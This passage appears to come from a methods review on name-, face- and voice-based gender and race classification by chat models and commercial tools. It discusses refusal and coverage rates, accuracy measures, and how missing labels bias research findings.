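| Middle Eastern | 0.8 | 37.5 | 49.1 |
| White | 1.2 | 36.6 | 58.3 |

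Refusal rates varied much more between models than between groups, but Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision both refused most often when the person was Asian, and each had a gap of more than 15 points between its highest and lowest group. Liao and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty, explicitly declined to answer, or gave a disclaimer about judging by appearance and left the question unanswered. Qwen2-VL mostly gave disclaimers, while Phi-3.5-Vision mostly refused outright.

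Ten images per group is a small sample, even with many replies per image. A single image that a model always refused would add ten percentage points to its group's refusal rate. The researchers repeated the test with ten real FairFace photographs per group, and the gaps persisted for both models, so a few odd images are a less likely explanation.

Refusing to judge personality is easier to defend than refusing "Describe this person", because a photograph is poor evidence of personality, while the second prompt asks only for what is visible. The gaps appeared with both types of question. The study describes selective refusal as specific to images, but Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates for text prompts varied with the group mentioned.

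The risk for a gender study is that a model labels some groups in the photographs less often than others. The VISTA audit doesn't measure this directly because it included no gender question.

### Newer image models

Newer models still often refuse prompts in tests that involve pictures of people. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sampled 300 prompts from four earlier tests of social bias and from three tasks of its own. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused prompts from the earlier tests at high rates but refused none from the new tasks.

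The new tasks also included a picture of a person, but the picture represented the user, and the request was for something unrelated, such as a story or an explanation of a term. A face alone was therefore not enough to cause a refusal. The information requested about the person seems to matter more.

Refusals also still vary between identical requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models to transform photographs of people, repeating each request five times under identical conditions. GPT refused more often than Gemini but was less consistent between repeats. Refusal rates also differed between image collections, so a rate from one collection may not apply to another. Neither of these studies measured how often a current model refuses a simple male-or-female question about a face.

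### Gender from a voice

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played 1,370 voice clips to eight audio models and asked directly for the speaker's gender. They used the speakers' self-identified gender as the reference label and matched each woman's clip with one of a man speaking the same words. GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to infer gender, which the researchers attribute to an explicit safeguard. Accuracy among the other models ranged from 36% for Llama-Omni to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

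Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, compared 13 models on recordings, mostly from public lectures. They counted refusals separately and reported total accuracy. The last column of the table is total accuracy divided by the share of clips the model didn't refuse.

| Model | Refused | Correct, all clips | Correct, clips not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 63.4% | 4.3% | 11.7% |
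| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Nine downloadable models, average | 0.6% | 92.9% | about 93% |

GPT-4o Audio's 11.7% accuracy is too low to be explained by ordinary errors, since guessing between two genders would be right about half the time. Many of the replies that weren't counted as refusals were probably hedged answers or other replies without a label. If so, the model declined more than 63.4% of the time, which would be closer to what Holtermann and colleagues found.

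The contrast with Gemini suggests that a developer's safeguards can matter more than the difficulty of the task. The safeguards may also differ between images and audio, since GPT-4o labelled faces in the FairFace test while GPT-4o Audio declined to label voices.

### The EU's rules on biometric data

The European Union's AI Act bans some systems that infer traits from biometric data, which includes data derived from a person's face or voice. Article 5(1)(g), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, covers systems that infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union, but it does not list gender.

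The ban applies only when a system meets several conditions at once, according to the European Commission guidelines summarized in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*. The German regulator's example of a banned system is a social media platform that infers users' sexual orientation from their photographs to target advertisements (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*).

A researcher who infers race from photographs therefore has to check whether this ban applies. Gender is not on the ban's list of traits, and names typed as text are not biometric data. Other rules, including data protection law, may apply in all these cases.

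## Measuring accuracy when some names go unanswered

A tool that skips difficult names can look better or worse than one that labels every name, depending on how the evaluator scores the skipped names. Many tests of name-to-gender tools use four measures introduced in *Gender Prediction Methods Based on First Names with genderizeR* (Wais, 2016), which also introduced a program for querying genderize.io.

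All four measures come from six counts. The first letter of each count's name is the person's reference label, and the second is the tool's answer. *mm* and *ff* are the numbers of men and women the tool labelled correctly, *mf* is the number of men it labelled female, *fm* is the number of women it labelled male, and *mu* and *fu* are the numbers of men and women it left unlabelled. *N* is the sum of all six, and *L* is the number of labelled names, *mm* + *ff* + *mf* + *fm*.

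| Measure | Formula | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Error with missing labels | (*mf* + *fm* + *mu* + *fu*) ÷ *N* | 1 − total accuracy |
| Error without missing labels | (*mf* + *fm*) ÷ *L* | 1 − conditional accuracy |
| Share missing | (*mu* + *fu*) ÷ *N* | 1 − coverage |
| Gender bias | (*mf* − *fm*) ÷ *L* | Labelled share of women − their true share, among labelled names |

A positive gender bias means that the tool counts too many women, and a negative one means that it counts too few. Wais's article explains the sign the wrong way round, taking a negative value to mean that the tool overestimates the share of women. In the article's worked example, the program labels 7 men female and 10 women male among 39 labelled names. The bias is (7 − 10) ÷ 39, or −7.7%, because the program has counted three women too few. A bias of zero doesn't mean that the labels are right. If a tool mislabels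 five of ten men and five of ten women, the errors cancel out and the bias is zero, even though half the labels are wrong.

### Namsor with and without a threshold

Domínguez-Díaz et al. published two versions of these counts for Namsor on their 5,779 names. One keeps every label, and the other applies Namsor's 0.55 threshold for unisex names.

| | All labels | Only labels above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
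| Men labelled male (*mm*) | 3,553 | 3,447 |
| Men labelled female (*mf*) | 258 | 149 |
| Men unlabelled (*mu*) | 0 | 215 |
| Women labelled female (*ff*) | 1,820 | 1,757 |
| Women labelled male (*fm*) | 148 | 111 |
| Women unlabelled (*fu*) | 0 | 100 |
| Error with missing labels | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Error without missing labels | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Share missing | 0% | 5.5% |
| Gender bias | +1.9% | +0.7% |

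The threshold raises Namsor's error rate to 575 ÷ 5,779 = 9.9% if missing labels count as errors, but lowers it to 260 ÷ 5,464 = 4.8% if they are excluded.

The article gives the share missing as 5.6%, but its counts give 315 ÷ 5,779, or 5.5%. The published figure may be the share for men alone (215 ÷ 3,811 = 5.6%). Gender-API's error without missing labels, at a similar threshold, is 5.4% in the article but 5.7% by the counts. Neither discrepancy changes a conclusion, and readers can find them only because the article includes the counts.

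The article reports that the threshold raised Namsor's F1, averaged over women and men, from 92.3% to 94.7%. The counts give the higher figure only if the calculation leaves out the 315 unlabelled people. If they count as people the tool failed to find, the threshold lowers F1 slightly, to 92.1%.

Domínguez-Díaz et al. describe the thresholded results as comparable to ChatGPT's, since GPT-4o mislabelled 3.9% of the names with its best prompt. But GPT-4o's figure covers all but one of the 5,779 names, while Namsor's 4.8% excludes the 315 names with the lowest confidence scores. On the remaining 5,464 names, GPT-4o's error rate would probably have been below 3.9%.

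### Classification with a reject option

A classifier that may leave cases undecided has a "reject option". Pipal and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections, and to later work by El-Yaniv, Wiener and Geifman on "selective classification", some of it on neural networks.

Leaving a name unanswered raises accuracy on the rest if the classifier is more likely to get that name wrong than the average name. Namsor had correctly labelled 169 (54%) of the 315 names its threshold removed. That is about the accuracy expected for names with a probability of 0.55 or less, and far below Namsor's 93.0% accuracy on the whole set. Removing these names raises its accuracy to 95.2%. Removing 315 names at random would have left its expected accuracy at 93.0%.

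How readily a classifier should decline depends on how harmful a missing label is compared with a wrong one. Suppose a wrong label does 1 unit of harm, a missing label does *d* units, and the best available label is right with probability *p*. Giving the label has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so declining is better when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*. Namsor's threshold of 0.55 corresponds to a *d* of 0.45. In the test, the threshold removed 146 wrong labels but created 315 missing ones, so it was worthwhile if a missing label does less than 46% of the harm of a wrong one (146 ÷ 315).

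This works only if the classifier gives lower scores to names that are harder to classify. Wais tried a series of cut-offs for genderize.io's probability on people who had written biographical articles. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.97 reduced the error rate among those labelled from 3.8% to 2.6%, while the unlabelled share grew from 3.4% to 12.4%. Raising it to 1.00 left 24.9% unlabelled, but the error rate rose to 3.4%.

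The likely reason is how Wais's program picks out the first name from a full name. It looks up every word and keeps the one with the most records. For the author "Pascual-Leone Pascual, Ana Ma", it picks "Ana", which is female with probability 0.99. A cut-off of 1.00 excludes "Ana" but not "Pascual", which is male with probability 1.00, so the program would label her male.

A higher threshold can also remove more names from some groups than from others. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) checked name-based labels against a survey of passengers in Washington, and 94% of the labels matched the gender people had reported. The researchers could have raised accuracy by keeping only labels with a confidence above 90%, but they used a cut-off of 51% because the stricter one would have disproportionately affected women and riders of colour.

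### Four classifiers on 10,000 Chinese names

Chat models often have no adjustable threshold, but they can behave as if they had one. Pipal and colleagues found this in their first study, which used Chinese names in Pinyin. The names came from a dataset of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies. The researchers kept names held by at least ten people and drew 2,500 from each of four bands ranging from mostly male to mostly female.

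The data showed how many women and men had each name, but not the gender of any particular person, so a label counted as correct if it matched the name's majority gender. In the table, majority agreement is the share of labelled names that got the correct label, and total agreement is the share of all names that did, with unlabelled names counted as errors.

| | Coverage | Majority agreement | Total agreement |
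|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini ranks first on majority agreement and genderize.io on total agreement, but neither column alone is a fair ranking. Majority agreement doesn't account for how few names Haiku and Qwen labelled. Total agreement rewards guessing, since a coin toss for every name would score about 50%, twice Gemini's score.

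Each name counts once in these scores, however common it is. When Pipal and colleagues weighted each name by the number of people who have it, genderize.io's majority agreement rose from 70.4% to 84.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 97.6%, because common names tend to be less ambiguous. Common names would appear more often in a study of real people, so the unweighted figures probably understate the agreement it would get.

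### The ceiling on individual accuracy

Majority agreement can reach 100%, but individual accuracy, the share of a name's bearers labeled correctly, can't exceed the share who have the name's majority gender. That share averages 79.7% over the 10,000 Chinese names.

Each classifier also has its own ceiling, because each labels different names.

| | Individual accuracy | Ceiling on the names it labelled | Gap (points) |
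|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 64.8% | 79.0% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 85.6% | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.3% | 84.2% | 8.9 |

The three language models labelled names that were more clearly male or female than those genderize.io labelled, which accounts for part of their lead. They also came closer to their ceilings. For names whose bearers were more than 80% one gender, Gemini agreed with the majority 95.7% of the time and Haiku 94.4%, against 80.5% for genderize.io. For names with a majority of 60% or less, every classifier's individual accuracy was between 50.9% and 52.0%, against a ceiling of 55.5%, so declining to label those names loses very little.

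More training data helps only up to a point. In *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*, Du and Zhang (2024) trained a model on 58 million Chinese records and tested it on 9,800 people from a census sample. It labelled 71.7% of them correctly from Pinyin, and its accuracy rose more slowly as the training set grew. A model given the original Chinese characters labelled 81.5% of the same people correctly, so the characters are the better input when they are available. Du and Zhang suggest that the highest accuracy possible from Pinyin lies between these two figures.

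### Western names

On names that are easier to classify, the classifiers differ little in accuracy, and coverage matters more. In their third study, Pipal and colleagues compared the classifiers' gender labels for cited political scientists with a human coder's. The table includes only authors whom both the classifier and the coder had labelled.

| | Correct | 95% interval | Authors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
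| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 96.1–99.6% | 258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.9% | 95.7–99.6% | 233 |
| Genderize.io | 97.4% | 95.2–99.1% | 229 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 94.8–98.9% | 270 |

The intervals overlap almost completely. However, Haiku gave many more correct labels than genderize.io, about 262 against 223. Haiku labelled 45 of the coded authors that genderize.io could not, and Gemini labelled 38.

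The sample exaggerates this advantage because it was chosen to include 40 authors for whom only a language model had predicted a gender in an earlier run. Such authors would probably make up a smaller share of an ordinary list of political scientists.

### What extra answers are worth

A prompt that gets more labels from a model usually lowers its conditional accuracy, and the new average hides how good the added labels are. To find out, subtract the old correct labels from the new ones. If coverage rises from *c*₁ to *c*₂ and conditional accuracy changes from *a*₁ to *a*₂, the accuracy of the added labels is

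(*c*₂*a*₂ − *c*₁*a*₁) ÷ (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

For Haiku's switch from the base prompt to the majority-gender question, the formula gives (0.55 − 0.08 × 0.94) ÷ 0.92 = 52%, little better than chance. The table shows the results for all three alternative prompts in Pipal and colleagues' test on 200 Chinese names.

| Change from the base prompt | Haiku: labels added | Haiku: correct among them | Gemini: labels added | Gemini: correct among them |
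|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic framing | 118 | 72% | 72 | 81% |
| Majority-gender question | 184 | 52% | 110 | 75% |
| Five labelled examples | 82 | 73% | 34 | 88% |

Even in Gemini's worst set of added labels, three out of four were correct. A researcher who kept the base prompt for its 94% accuracy would have avoided 28 wrong labels but missed about 82 correct ones.

The formula assumes that the model's first labels stay the same under the new prompt, which nobody checked. This assumption makes little difference for Haiku with the majority-gender question, because the base prompt had labelled only 16 names. Of the other 184 labels, 51% were correct if all 16 were right under the new prompt, and 60% if none were. Gemini had labelled 52 names at first. If all 52 were right under the majority-gender question, about 72% of the added labels were correct, and if fewer were right, that share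 was higher.

Sixteen names are also too few to establish Haiku's starting accuracy. It got 15 of 16 correct (94%), which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to nearly 100%. On the full 10,000 names, the same prompt had a majority agreement of 85.1%, so the 94% was probably partly luck. The estimate for the 184 added labels is uncertain too, with an interval of roughly 44% to 59%.

### Comparing classifiers on the same names

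Conditional accuracy counts only the names a classifier labelled, so two classifiers may score differently because they labelled different names. One remedy is to score both on the names that both labelled.

On the Chinese names, Haiku's majority agreement was almost 15 points higher than genderize.io's. But each scored 85.4% on the 735 names that both labelled, so Haiku's whole lead came from which names it labelled. Gemini kept part of its lead, scoring 87.7% against genderize.io's 80.9% on the 2,308 names that both labelled.

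Comparing two classifiers only on names that both label leaves out the names that only one of them labels. Genderize.io had no label for 2,069 of the Chinese names. Gemini labelled about a quarter of those, with a majority agreement of 87.7%. Using Gemini only for the names that genderize.io can't label would raise total agreement from 55.8% to about 60.5%.

Another remedy is to match coverage by having each classifier leave the same share of names unlabelled. The tool with the higher coverage keeps only its most confident labels, as many as the other tool produced. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* took a similar approach with the 5,779 names that Domínguez-Díaz et al. later reused. For the results in the last column, each tool could leave up to 25% of the names unlabelled, and the researchers set its thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another.

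| | Error with missing labels | Error without missing labels | Share missing | Error without missing labels, up to 25% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-API | 7.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Namsor | 12.8% | 4.3% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Genderize.io | 14.3% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| Gender-guesser | 22.2% | 2.6% | 20.1% | 2.3% |

At default settings, gender-guesser, a free program with a hand-checked name list, has the lowest error without missing labels, but only because it leaves a fifth of the names unclassified. When the three commercial tools were allowed to leave as many names unclassified, they all made fewer errors than gender-guesser.

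Namsor's results also show how comparing studies on one measure can mislead. Its error without missing labels rose from 4.3% in this test to 7.0% in Domínguez-Díaz et al.'s, so Namsor appears to have got worse. But its error with missing labels fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, because the later version labelled every name. The two tests also entered names differently, so the improvement may not come entirely from Namsor.

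In their tests of chat models, Pipal and colleagues matched coverage only for race. Haiku labelled about half of the North Carolina voters, with an accuracy of 89.3%. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter records, labelled all of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. On the voters that both labelled, pyethnicity scored 90.0%, slightly more than Haiku. On the half of voters for which pyethnicity was most confident, it scored 94.1%. It scored only 66.6% on the voters Haiku had left unlabelled, which confirms that these were the harder cases.

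Matching coverage requires a confidence score for at least one of the classifiers, and ChatGPT's stated confidence was too coarse for this. Researchers can reduce the coverage of a tool like Namsor to match a chat model's, but they often can't do the reverse. Equal coverage also doesn't mean the classifiers label the same kinds of people. Pyethnicity's most confident half included 29.4% of the Black voters, while Haiku labelled 25.0% of them.

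### When a missing label is an error

If a study needs a label and the name clearly supports one, a missing label is an error. A model that answers "Unknown" for Elizabeth has failed at the task, whatever the reason. Total accuracy counts every missing label as an error, which is too strict for a name shared equally by women and men.

When a name is ambiguous, "Unknown" may be the best answer, and an evaluator can count it as a correct abstention. The evaluator must decide before the test which names are too ambiguous to label. Suppose these are the 1,496 Chinese names with a gender majority of 60% or less. Haiku left about 1,424 of them unlabelled and would get credit for each. But a model that always answered "Unknown" would get all 1,496 right, so the evaluator must also count abstentions on clear names. Haiku left about 4,425 of the 5,000 clearest names unlabelled.

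If the test data don't show how ambiguous each name is, people can check a sample of the unlabelled names. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, human raters looked at 17 user names that the tool genderComputer had left unlabelled, and labelled 14 male and 3 female. The raters may have been wrong about some, but they evidently saw clues the tool had not used.

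An evaluator can also count a missing label as part of an error. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* proposes a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

weighted error = (*mf* + *fm* + *w*(*mu* + *fu*)) ÷ (*L* + *w*(*mu* + *fu*))

At *w* = 0 this measure excludes missing labels, and at *w* = 1 it counts them as errors. The researchers used *w* = 0.2, so a wrong label counted five times as much as a missing one. At that weight, Namsor's 0.55 threshold reduces its error in the later test from 7.0% to 5.8%, but at *w* = 1 the threshold raises the error to 9.9%.

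The weight given to wrong labels can decide which classifier a researcher should use. On the Chinese names, genderize.io gave 55.8 correct labels and 23.5 wrong ones per 100 names, while Gemini gave 24.9 and 3.5. Genderize.io thus gave about 31 more correct labels and 20 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if the harm of a wrong label is more than about 1.5 times the benefit of a correct one. A researcher might choose genderize.io if they will check every label by hand, or Gemini if they will publish the labels unchecked.

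No single weight suits every study, so researchers should normally report missing labels separately and let readers apply their own.

### What a paper should report

The six counts are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use them to calculate every measure in this section except the ceiling and the matched comparisons. They also help catch mistakes. According to PeerJ's *Review History* for the article by Domínguez-Díaz et al., a reviewer noticed that the men in the draft's table added up to 1,968 and the women to 3,811, the reverse of the totals in the text. The published table has the correct totals.

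For chat models, the paper should divide the two counts of missing labels, *mu* and *fu*, into explicit refusals, "Unknown" answers, hedged answers and unusable output, because a different prompt might fix only some of these. It should also state whether the prompt offered "Unknown" as an answer, and whether measures such as F1 and kappa include the unlabelled names.

Pipal and colleagues recommend reporting coverage, conditional accuracy and total accuracy together, and comparing classifiers on common cases and at matched coverage. They also advise reporting coverage by group, because overall coverage can be 90% even when the model labelled hardly anyone in one group. For ambiguous names, reports should give the ceiling alongside the accuracy figure, because an individual accuracy of 78% is poor if the ceiling is 98% but close to the best possible if it is 80%.

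The PeerJ reviewers asked for confidence intervals, the origins of the names, an explanation of how the reference labels were made, and repeated runs. They requested the repeated runs after reading in the draft that GPT-3.5 "performs poorly". In the published article, GPT-3.5's accuracy is 94.2% over 20 runs of the base prompt.

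## How missing labels distort the findings of a study

A study can reach a wrong conclusion even if its classifier labels people correctly, when the people left unlabelled differ from those labelled. Statisticians call this selection bias. Suppose a company employs 100 women and 100 men, and a chat model correctly labels 90 of the women and 60 of the men, leaving the rest unlabelled. Women then make up 60% of the labelled employees (90 of 150) but only half of the workforce.

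If *p* is the true share of women, and the classifier labels a share *w* of the women and a share *m* of the men, all correctly, the apparent share of women is

*pw* ÷ (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

When *w* and *m* are equal, they cancel out and the result is *p*, however low coverage is. The bias comes from the difference in coverage between women and men.

### Women's share of the Olympic athletes

The Olympic data illustrate this bias. The 134,732 athletes included roughly 33,700 women (about 25%) and 101,000 men. The table below shows how many remain after subtracting the "Unknown" answers that Alexopoulos and colleagues counted for their research prompt.

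| Facts in the prompt | Women labelled | Men labelled | Coverage, women | Coverage, men | Women's apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 16,600 | 48,500 | 49% | 48% | 25% |
| First name and country | 26,900 | 80,100 | 80% | 79% | 25% |
| First and last name | 10,500 | 12,700 | 31% | 13% | 45% |
| First and last name and country | 24,100 | 60,800 | 71% | 60% | 28% |

Alexopoulos and colleagues did not report these shares. The calculation assumes that every athlete not labeled "Unknown" was labeled correctly, and it relies on their rounded figure of 25%. If the true share was 24.5% or 25.5%, the 45% becomes 42% or 48%, so rounding can't explain the distortion.

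The proportion of people labelled is, alone, a poor guide to the size of the bias. ChatGPT labelled more athletes when given full names and countries than when given first names alone, but the resulting share of women was further from the true share. A researcher who didn't know the athletes' sex could not have told from the labels which of the four shares to trust.

### Unlabelled authors in published studies

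In *Revisiting gender bias research in bibliometrics*, Lee, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reviewed 70 papers and found that many dropped people without a gender label. They warn that this practice affects some ethnic groups more than others, because gender is harder to determine from Chinese and Korean names.

The number of people dropped can be large. In *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026), 32% of about 6.5 million authors had no gender label. *Gender representation in highly cited endodontic research* excluded only 26 authors, or 2.45%, but 23 of them were from China. Dropping them can hardly change the overall share of women but could change an estimate for China.

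*Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) excluded every country where more than 33% of authors had no label, which left 95 countries. This avoids publishing misleading national figures, but the results cover fewer countries.

Researchers sometimes try to work out which way missing labels bias a result. *The Role of Gender in Scholarly Authorship* kept only first names that belonged to one gender at least 95% of the time in US records. It notes that ambiguous names are more likely to belong to women, so excluding them may slightly understate women's share.

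*The gender gap in science* used the same 95% cut-off with genderize.io and excluded 3.7 million authors. The excluded names were, on average, split almost evenly between women and men, which the paper cites as a sign that dropping them caused no bias. But dropping them avoids bias only if they have the same share of women as the 35.5 million authors who remained. If, for example, women were 35% of the remaining authors and half of the excluded ones, the true share would be about 36%, so the bias would be small.

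Missing labels can also distort comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared 216 papers that had a citation diversity statement with 432 similar papers that did not. Women's names made up 30.8% of cited authors' names in the papers with a statement and 23.8% in those without. The share of men's names hardly differed, but the share of names that gender-guesser couldn't classify was 8.6 percentage points lower in the papers with a statement.

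Some of those unclassified authors must be women, so the 7.0-point difference probably overstates how many more women the papers cited. If 40% of the unclassified authors in both groups were women, the real difference would be 7.0 − 0.4 × 8.6, or about 3.6 points.

### The age gap between White and Black voters

Measuring selection bias directly requires knowing the true category of every person, including those the classifier left unlabelled. Pipal and colleagues had this information for 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. They added each voter's age and party registration, then compared the results from each classifier's labels with those from self-reported race. There appears to be no equivalent test for gender.

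Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about half of the voters. It left 75.0% of the Black voters unlabelled, compared with 67.5% of the White, 29.4% of the Asian and 18.2% of the Hispanic voters. Black voters made up 25% of the sample, but these rates imply that they were only about 13% of the voters Haiku labelled. Haiku also labelled some Black voters as another race, so the Black share based on its labels was 9.7%.

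The missing labels also distorted the difference in average age between White and Black voters. White voters averaged 54.4 years and Black voters 50.1, a gap of 4.3 years. With Haiku's labels the gap was 10.3 years, which is 6.0 years too large (95% interval 4.7 to 7.4).

Haiku tended to label the younger Black voters. Those it left unlabelled averaged 51.5 years, which means that those it labelled averaged about 46. Low coverage alone can't explain this, because the average age would have stayed close to 50.1 if Haiku had labelled a random quarter of Black voters.

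Most of the selection came from "Unknown" answers. Black voters who got an "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, and leaving out only the voters with that answer makes the age gap look 3.4 years wider than it is. Explicit refusals had the opposite effect. The Black voters Haiku refused to classify averaged 47.5 years old, and leaving out only the refused voters makes the gap look 1.3 years narrower than it is.

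Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make younger people easier to label, but they can't confirm this with their data. Similarly, if a model in a gender study labels younger women more readily than older ones, a comparison of women's and men's career lengths will be wrong even if every label is right.

### Splitting the bias into two parts

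Wrong labels and missing labels both contributed to the 6.0-year error. Pipal and colleagues separate them with this identity:

*D* − *T* = (*D* − *S*) + (*S* − *T*)

*T* is the true gap among all voters, *D* is the gap according to the classifier's labels, and *S* is the gap among only the voters it labelled, calculated with their self-reported race. The total bias, *D* − *T*, is the sum of *D* − *S* and *S* − *T*, because *S* cancels out. *D* − *S* is the bias from misclassification, since the voters are the same and only the labels differ. *S* − *T* is the bias from selection, since the race data are correct in both and only the set of voters differs.

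| | Voters included | Source of race | Age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | All | Self-report | 4.3 |
| *S* | Labelled by Haiku | Self-report | 8.7 |
| *D* | Labelled by Haiku | Haiku | 10.3 |

Selection therefore accounts for 4.4 years of the bias and misclassification for 1.6. A classifier that labels everyone has no selection bias, because *S* then equals *T*.

The same missing labels distorted another finding much less. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. Haiku's labels understated the gap by 19.1 points, but missing labels caused only 4.2 points of that error. Most of it came from voters with the wrong label. When a classifier mixes two groups, each group's average usually moves toward the other's, which shrinks the gap between them.

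### Filling the gaps with another tool

A researcher can keep the chat model's labels and use a second tool to label the people the model left unlabeled. Pipal and colleagues did this for Haiku with pyethnicity, the neural network trained on voter records. The bias in the age gap fell from 6.0 years to −0.1 years (95% interval −0.9 to 0.7).

This removed the selection bias but not the misclassification. For party registration, the combined labels understated the gap by 26.2 points, compared with 19.1 points with Haiku alone. The near-perfect age result therefore doesn't mean the added labels were accurate, since some of their errors probably cancelled out.

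The method needs a second tool that can label nearly everyone and is reasonably accurate on the names the first tool left unlabeled. Such a tool is hard to find for Chinese names written in Latin letters. Pipal and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the added labels.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

Some tools return a probability for each name, so a study can count everyone without choosing a label. According to *The gender gap in science*, 59% of people named Robin in genderize.io's data were women, so each Robin would count as 0.59 of a woman and 0.41 of a man. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) favours this approach for race. With a 90% threshold, most of the methods it tested overrepresented White authors among those they kept.

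In the North Carolina data, probabilities of race gave good estimates of a group's share but poor estimates of differences between groups. The Black share estimated from pyethnicity's probabilities was within 0.3 percentage points of the true share. But every estimate that used probabilities as weights understated the registration gap, by 58% to 81%, because a voter whose race was uncertain counted partly toward both groups.

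BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and the outcome together, came within 3 points of the true registration gap. It requires race probabilities for every voter and assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, a person's name is unrelated to the outcome. Pipal and colleagues know of no validated equivalent for gender.

### Checking a sample by hand

Researchers can check whether the unlabelled people differ from the labelled ones by looking up the gender of a random sample of them. In the Olympic example with full names and no country, ChatGPT answered "Unknown" for about 111,500 athletes. If a researcher looked up a random 1,000 of these, about 208 would be women. Applying that share, 20.8%, to all the unlabelled athletes and adding the 10,500 women already labelled gives an estimate that 25% of all the athletes are women, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage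 points.

Some labels will be wrong, so they need checking too. Kwiek (2026), in *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, used genderize.io to study 465,707 highly cited scientists. About a quarter had a probability below 0.90 and counted as unknown. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 reduced coverage from 74.6% to 61.9%, but women's share of the labelled scientists stayed close to 21%. This is reassuring about names with probabilities between 0.90 and 0.99, but it doesn't show whether the unlabelled quarter differ from the rest.

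Kwiek also had a reviewer look up 300 scientists without seeing genderize.io's results. The reviewer could determine the gender of 259. Genderize.io had classified 130 of these as female, but the reviewer found only 105 women. The sample wasn't representative of all the scientists, so this difference can't be applied directly to the 21%, but it suggests that figure could be too high. The 41 unresolved cases show that hand checking also leaves some labels missing.

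*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a general way to combine a small checked sample with predictions for everyone. For the share of women, it amounts to

average prediction for everyone + average of (true value − prediction) in the checked sample

where a woman counts as 1 and a man as 0. An unlabelled person can get a placeholder such as 0.5. If the checked sample is random, the second term corrects for a poor placeholder as well as for wrong labels, although poor predictions make the result less precise.

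Related methods can correct estimates of differences between groups. One, design-based supervised learning, works even if the model's labels are badly biased, according to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). It requires that everyone had a known, non-zero chance of being checked. A researcher who checks only people with an easily found web page does not meet this requirement.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the data. For the Olympic athletes, that would mean looking up 6,700 to 13,500 people, many more than the 1,000 in the example above. The number needed depends mainly on the precision the researcher wants and the quality of the predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and free software for calculating it.

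### Bounding the answer

Without any information about the unlabelled people, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of women. The share is lowest if all the unlabelled people are men and highest if they are all women. The difference between these two bounds equals the share of people who are unlabelled. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

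| | Missing labels | Women among the labelled | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic athletes, full name | 83% | 45% | 8% | 91% |
| Olympic athletes, first name and country | 21% | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| Authors in *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* | 32% | 38% | 26% | 58% |
| Highly cited scientists in Kwiek | 25% | 21% | 15% | 41% |

If the labels are correct, the bounds are narrow enough to establish that women are a minority among the highly cited scientists, but not among the 6.5 million authors. Bounds on a difference between women and men are even wider, because each unlabelled person could belong to either group. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

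A plausible assumption about the unlabelled authors narrows the range. If women make up between 30% and 50% of the unlabelled authors in *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science*, they make up between 35% and 42% of all authors. Readers who find the 30% to 50% assumption unrealistic can substitute their own.

Knowing why labels are missing can also help narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) distinguished between the reasons HIV results were missing in Malawi, and got narrower bounds than it would have by only separating missing results from observed ones. Separating "unknown" answers from explicit refusals might help in the same way, since Haiku's affected voters of different ages.

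### Modelling the missing labels

Statistical models can estimate the missing labels, but each model relies on an assumption about why they are missing. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) explains two common assumptions. Data are "missing completely at random" if the gaps have no systematic cause, in which case dropping the unlabelled people does not distort the findings. Data are "missing at random" if the gaps have a cause that the researcher has recorded and can account for.

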